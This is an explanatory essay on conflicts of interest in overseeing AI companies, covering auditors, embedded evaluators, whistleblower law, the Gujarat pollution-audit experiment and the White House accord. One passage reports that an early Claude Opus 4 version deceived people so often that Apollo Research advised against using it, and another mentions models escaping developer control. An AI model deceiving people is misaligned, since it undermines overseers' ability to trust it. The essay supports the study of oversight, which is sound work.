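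AI development moves too fast for the usual yearly audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, with quick reviews when something changes. They also favour combining an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists, who are harder for managers to influence. But outsiders who see the company's code could leak it. The company could reduce that risk by letting them examine sensitive material only in a secure room.

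### The European code of practice

The European Union has applied much of this thinking to AI companies in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to define clear responsibilities at every level of the organisation for managing "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. They also promise to give the people responsible enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture.

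The code names four responsibilities. It presumes that a large company has met the requirement to define them if the company assigns them as follows, as far as its models' risks make this appropriate:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
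| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners of the risk and checking their work | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the process is adequate | A chief auditor or similar person, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent |

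Gomez and colleagues note that the company can decide how to organise the assurance and whether to bring in outsiders. Under the code, sufficient resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for the staff who assess risks, and no retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

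The rule about monitoring is the most demanding part. Under it, Jared Kaplan, who administered Anthropic's safety policy while he was chief science officer, could not have been the executive who monitors the risk, because he helped run the research. But a company may meet the code's requirements in other ways. The restriction also covers only activities that create the risk, such as research and product development, so the monitoring executive could run another department with a stake in the results, such as lobbying.

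### Google's responsibility team

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 people working on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer was part of a larger reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

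The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes the *Journal*'s story. It also studies how people interact with chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

Some members of the team feared that the move would make their research less independent and leave them less able to detect threats. They expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. Several asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

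Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, that Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, gave assurances about the team's access, computing power, headcount and ability to publish.

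The move has some merit. At DeepMind, the testers worked for the organisation whose models they tested, and that organisation also runs the forum that approves releases. A policy executive, who has no model to finish, may be less impatient for a launch.

But lobbyists want governments to trust their company and regulate it lightly. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with a chatbot make some lonely people feel worse. A product executive might want to launch anyway and fix the problem later. A policy executive might accept a delay but not want the finding published while legislators are debating a law on chatbots. So although leaving DeepMind could make the team freer to criticise a launch, it could also make it harder for the team to tell the public why.

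King's assurance about publishing matters for this reason, but Alphabet may be able to override it with an instruction as easily as it could override the promises that worried DeepMind Health's reviewers.

Google has also argued for moving responsibility teams closer to development. In April 2024 it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The arguments for separation and closeness are both reasonable, since testers face the same trade-off between access and freedom as review boards. A company could get some of each by keeping testers where the models are built and having a board committee approve their budget, senior appointments and publications.

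### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation has gone further than AI in separating employees' reviews from their employer's interests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do some of its safety work under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, a unit of employees acts on the FAA's behalf to check that designs and aircraft meet federal rules. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA does not have to hire thousands of engineers to repeat their work, but they are reviewing the work of the company that pays them.

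Congress investigated this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation Committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives did not give the FAA important information, according to AirInsight. In some cases, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough, Business Jet Traveler reported.

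These representatives had enough expertise to spot the problem, but they reported it to their employer, which was not supposed to make the final judgement.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses a survey Boeing conducted of its representatives in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Some of the 39% may have resisted the pressure, so the figure does not show how many approved something unsafe. The 29% is more worrying in one respect, because a company that relies on reports of pressure will not hear from people who are afraid to make them.

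Their fear was reasonable. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). The FAA alleged that managers at one plant had harassed unit members to make them inspect aircraft faster and had threatened to replace them. After one manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion, although the FAA considered the manager highly qualified.

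Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve new members of these units at makers of large passenger aircraft, and it assigns its own staff to advise members. Manufacturers may not stop members from talking to the FAA, and they have to disclose more safety-critical information. Supervisors who interfere with members' work can face civil penalties. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

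The act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against members through salaries and the order of furloughs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards (Ars Technica, *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*).

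The reforms therefore did not stop managers from applying pressure, but may have made it easier for members to resist and for the FAA to find out. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so the crashes do not show that reviews by employees always fail.

Employees who review AI models have less protection than Boeing's representatives had even before the reforms. Boeing's representatives applied federal safety standards on behalf of an agency that could ground the aircraft, while an AI company's testers usually apply a policy that their own managers wrote and can change.

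### Pay, promotion and access to the board

A company can remove some of the pressure on reviewers by not offering them bonuses for launching a model. This is much simpler than trying to balance the bonus with a penalty. Suppose a risk specialist will get $40,000 if a model launches this quarter, but will have to pay a penalty if it later causes a disaster. If the public would accept a 1% chance of disaster, the penalty would have to be $4 million to give the specialist the same limit, because 1% of $4 million is $40,000, and few employees could pay that much.

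Paying reviewers for each flaw they find would create the opposite problem, because they could earn more by reporting trivial flaws. A fixed salary avoids both incentives.

Shares are harder to deal with, because AI companies often pay employees partly in stock. If a delay would lower the share price by 1%, a reviewer with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000 by recommending it. The company could pay reviewers entirely in cash, but if it grew quickly, they might end up much poorer than colleagues who build models, and the best candidates might avoid the job. As a compromise, the company could let new reviewers sell their shares first and then pay them a higher salary than their former colleagues. Even then, some bias would probably remain, as it did among the flat-fee agents in the valuation experiment.

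Promotions can matter as much as bonuses. If the head of product writes a reviewer's appraisal, the reviewer has a reason to please the head of product, however the company calculates the reviewer's salary. So does a reviewer who hopes to move to a product team. The company could have a manager outside product development write appraisals, and guarantee reviewers a comparable job when they leave the review team.

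Reviewers also need a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. A right to contact directors in an emergency is better than nothing, but using it would look like an accusation. If the head of testing meets alone with a board committee every month, holding the meeting doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, and directors can ask about things the reviewer might not have thought worth reporting.

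Under professional standards for internal audit, the board should authorise the appointment and removal of the chief auditor, which makes it harder for an executive to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A company could apply the same rule to the people who lead its safety tests. They would still be employees, and directors might still side with the chief executive, but someone outside management would have to hear the reasons for a dismissal before it took effect.

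### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He had been warning for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason, and he believed those warnings were the real reason for his dismissal. His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

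Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

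OpenAI answered on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their letter, but did not say what the breach was. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to continue with plans to bring outside assessors into the company.

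People outside OpenAI cannot tell which account is right. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing them or violating the researchers' privacy. It had also tolerated blunt public criticism. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But the three researchers had been prominent in warning about a problem that could slow the company down, and OpenAI has not made its evidence public.

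Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators. A researcher who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing the evidence by showing all of it to someone both sides trust, letting that person publish a conclusion, and giving the remaining staff precise rules about what they may share.

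The three researchers addressed their letter to the board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. OpenAI has not said whether the committee examined the dismissals. If it did not, the directors who oversee safety let management judge whether it had treated its critics fairly.

### Whistleblower protection in California

In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some of these employees since 1 January 2026. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. A company may not prevent them from reporting certain information or punish them for reporting it.

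The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be a kind the act lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

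The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety job who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

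An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that offered only a vague claim that the employee had breached its trust would find that hard to defend in court, though one with good evidence could still win. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

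The act is less helpful when the danger is still uncertain. If a test result can reasonably mean either that a model is dangerous or that the test was faulty, an employee may struggle to show a specific and substantial danger. Yet a warning would often be most useful at that point, because the company still has time to run a better test. The act also does not cover engineers who do not work on safety, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law.

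The act might protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if they concerned a serious enough danger. It would not protect what he told METR, because outside evaluators are not on its list of people an employee can report to.

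## Outside evaluators and who pays them

The outside evaluators missing from California's list have one clear advantage over the employees the act protects because an AI company cannot deny them a promotion. But the company usually chooses its evaluators, pays them, decides what they may see and has a say in what they publish. Each of these can recreate the conflict of interest that hiring an outsider was meant to remove.

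### How a company can influence an outsider

Suppose again that a new model may be able to break into well-protected computer systems. The company asks three firms about testing it and hires the one whose past reports were mildest. It gives the firm a week and the same access as an ordinary customer, so the firm cannot test the model without its safeguards. The firm reports that most of its attacks failed and that it needed more time. The company publishes only the first finding, so the public gets a misleading endorsement from an independent expert even though nobody has lied.

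According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI companies that show evaluators confidential information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. Readers of a published result may not know whether the company softened it or withheld a worse one.

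Payment can distort an evaluator's verdict even if the company imposes no restrictions. Some evidence comes from credit ratings, because companies that issue bonds often pay the agency that rates them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

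A second study they cite found that, at one rating agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt were more accurate than the more business-oriented staff who issued them. Both groups worked for the same agency, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than whether they were outsiders.

AI companies tend to present outside testing as an addition to their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outsiders "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise. This approach is reasonable for a company that lacks experts, but it is a weak safeguard against a conflict of interest, because a company that decides when outside testing is appropriate can skip it when it expects bad results.

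### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditors, who visit in three seasons to measure what comes out of its drains and chimneys.

The factories, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, but factories paid 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

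With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
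3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

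Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to factories that had stayed in the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was there:

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of smoke particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' readings of smoke particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
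| How much more often auditors than back-checkers found a factory within the limit, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for smoke particles, while the back-checks found that 59% were over it. The auditors seem to have favoured numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

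Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at factories in the reformed system than at the others, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. They also did not work by making auditing more profitable, because taking real measurements cost about as much as the extra pay.

The factories responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mainly because the factories released cleaner water. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It usually responded mildly when a factory was slightly over the limit,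 but factories at more than ten times the limit faced closure or the loss of their electricity in over 70% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but say these figures rest on strong assumptions. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

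A little arithmetic shows why the changes work better together. Suppose an honest but unwelcome report would cost an auditor future business worth *R*. A false report has a chance *q* of discovery, and discovery costs the auditor *L*. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when

*q* × *L* > *R*.

If *R* is $4 million and the chance of discovery, *q*, is one in five, the penalty has to be more than $20 million. Assigning auditors centrally brings *R* close to zero because the company no longer decides who gets the work, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But if nobody checks the auditors, *q* is also close to zero, and they could skip the measurements and keep the money, or take a bribe.

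### What AI companies could copy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. It argues that charitable donations have kept independent assessment going so far but are too small and unpredictable to support it on a larger scale.

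With a common fund, an evaluator could upset one company without losing most of its income. It could still lose funding for upsetting all of them if the companies controlled the fund or could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board is funded through a trust and still had to worry about what would happen when the money ran out. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, an online essay, suggests that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on an evaluator's board. A compulsory levy would protect evaluators further, because a company could not cancel it after a bad report.

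Random assignment would be harder for AI companies. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job, while few organisations can test whether an advanced model would help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who face this problem. For AI, a public body could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators and appoint one for three years, without asking the company which it prefers.

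Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, and a second team can repeat the tests months later. A factory's waste water changes from day to day, so the engineers had to return quickly. But if the second team gets a more alarming result, it may just be better at drawing out what the model can do. Back-checks would therefore work best on plain questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a test it reported or whether a safeguard blocks the requests it is meant to block. They would be less help in deciding whether a model is safe enough, because honest experts disagree about that.

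The same difficulty makes accuracy bonuses risky. If evaluators earned more when their findings matched a second team's, they might stick to familiar tests that both teams would use and stop looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. An honest report on an AI model improves safety only if it reaches someone who can delay or prevent the model's release.

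### Rules for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors with secure access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims and practices. The auditors would examine finished models as well as models that a company uses only internally, read records of how it makes safety decisions, and interview staff.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It says the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a careful audit currently leaves some possibility that the company has misled its auditors.

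The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships to protect their independence. The coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure may not be enough by itself, but it would let a regulator or board reject an auditor with unsuitable ties. The paper also calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

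Another safeguard is a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. An auditor who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it, and someone who has just left one may have to audit their own work or that of friends. But recent employees know best where to look, and much of their knowledge would be out of date by the end of a long cooling-off period.

Many people with the right expertise to audit AI companies have worked for them and may still own shares. A critical report could cost these auditors money, or might benefit them if they own shares in a rival. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. An auditor who kept them would have to stay away from that company and its close competitors, which could rule out most of the work. American rules allow members of an audit committee to own up to 10% of a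 company's shares, a limit that would be far too high for these auditors.

If an auditor also sells the company other services, a harsh audit puts that income at risk as well. American law restricts the other services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit. AI evaluators could follow the same rule, though small ones may need consulting work to survive.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if audits became standard. That is a reason to look carefully at their claim that AI needs more auditing, but less of a reason to distrust the safeguards, because these would restrict their own organisations too.

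### From outside tester to embedded evaluator

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people so often in some situations that Apollo advised against using that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice when it released the model in May 2025 and said that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. Anthropic released a later version, which it had trained further.

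The outside evaluators and the employees agreed about the fault, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing verdict. But Anthropic itself judged whether the further training had made the model safe enough to release. An evaluator who briefly sees one version can identify a problem without being able to follow what the company does about it.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap by working inside the company. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and promised to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access.

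Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and give the public a fuller account of the risks. With that access, an evaluator could have followed the repair of Claude Opus 4 from beginning to end. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Even full access would do little to inform the public if evaluators could not publish their findings.

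Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first partner for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the project, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it said in the same announcement that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system.

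Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small nonprofit might not be. Anthropic also plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work with other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Several evaluators who can compare findings would be harder to mislead than one.

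Accenture's main business is a bigger problem than the fee. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to large companies. If its evaluators found that a new model was too dangerous to release, Accenture's consultants would have less to sell. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is a qualification, as Anthropic says, but it comes from the same commercial work that creates the conflict.

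On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept payment that depends on its findings.

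Accenture appears not to meet the condition on commercial business. A fixed fee would satisfy the condition on payment, even if Anthropic paid it. But the payment condition is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator who knows that bad news could end the contract has a reason to report good news even without a bonus for it. The reforms in Gujarat went further by taking away factories' power to choose their auditors.

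METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it was in talks to take part in Anthropic's embedded evaluations at its own expense. A company cannot threaten to stop paying an evaluator it does not pay, but it can still restrict the evaluator's access. METR also depends on company employees who are willing to talk to it. OpenAI's dismissal of its main contact with METR may have made that harder, whatever the reason.

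METR refuses the companies' money, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks has also called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials have also distrusted evaluators with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters favour slower AI development.

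Some of these objections are stronger than others. A friendship with someone at Anthropic is worth disclosing, because it could make an evaluator lenient towards Anthropic or harsh towards its rivals. A belief that AI is dangerous is closer to a professional opinion, and barring evaluators who hold it would exclude many of the people who have studied the danger most. But an evaluator whose donors share that belief may find it easier to publish alarming results than reassuring ones. Using evaluators with different kinds of funding would help, because they are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction.

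### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

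The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to do four things:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
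2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls, with reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. But the phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor does. If a company intends its controls to stop only the crudest attacks, an auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, so the audited companies will help write the rules for their own audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor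 or a single testing method.

The accord also does not require the board committee to choose the AI auditor, the way an American audit committee chooses a company's financial auditor. If the chief executive hires the AI auditor and the committee only reads the reports, the auditor still has a reason to please the chief executive.

Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and said that this was better than companies assessing only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The description fits the joint standards better than the audits, since the auditors are supposed to be independent of the companies. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

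Everything in the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. At first it had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

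| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

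No deadline had passed by 6 December, so nobody had yet broken or fully kept the promise. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The last commitment is the weakest, because the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

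Some companies had already done part of what they promised. Anthropic chose Accenture eleven days before signing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have board safety committees that include no company executives. Google's AGI Futures Council would probably not count as an independent committee, because senior managers belong to it. The commitment does not define "independent", so whether Accenture counts as an independent auditor depends on the definition used.

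### Laws, regulators and self-regulators

A law can require an outside evaluation without changing who chooses the evaluator. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or when the company started looking early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator, so it would normally pay for the evaluation as well. Under the code, evaluators should also have appropriate access to a model, but there is little detail on how much access that means.

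The California act that protects safety employees also requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators. This is useful because readers can learn that a company tested a model entirely by itself, but the act still lets companies decide whether to hire outside evaluators at all.

Other American laws go further. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation. Validation should keep out auditors who lack the skills or ignore basic standards. But if a company can choose freely among validated auditors, it can still pick the one it expects to be most lenient.

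To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies and punish poor work. Listed companies and brokers must fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot cut the board's budget or replace its leaders. In the earlier formula, the board raises *q*, the chance of discovery, and *L*, the loss that follows from it. It does much less about *R*, because companies still hire their own auditors.

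In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them from the industry. The brokers pay for it through fees, and firms that deal with the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most of its rules. Its board includes people from the industry and members of the public.

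A body like this could attract experts more easily than a government agency, because it could pay more. The compulsory fees would work like the central fund in Gujarat, since no company could stop paying after a bad inspection. If the body employed its own inspectors, companies could also no longer choose who examined them.

An AI equivalent of FINRA would have far fewer members, which weakens the comparison. FINRA regulates thousands of firms, so no single firm has much effect on its budget. The AI equivalent would get most of its funding from the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies would also employ most of the qualified experts, so many inspectors would come from the companies they inspected or hope to work there later. Cooling-off periods would therefore matter more than they do in finance, as would the share of board seats held by people from outside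 the industry.

Hassabis had an interest in the proposal too, because he ran one of the laboratories such a body would regulate. Large companies can usually afford inspections more easily than start-ups, and they often prefer a regulator they help design to one a legislature designs without them. Like DeepMind's plan for a 3-3-3 board, the proposal could be sincere and still serve the interests of the person who made it.

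A government agency with its own testers would not need the companies' money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for the US government. But its budget and leadership depend on politicians, who may want rapid economic growth or a lead over China as much as any founder wants to launch a product. Trump announced the accord at an event where he also praised the growth that AI would bring. Publicly funded evaluators would therefore need fixed terms and the right to publish, to protect them from the government.
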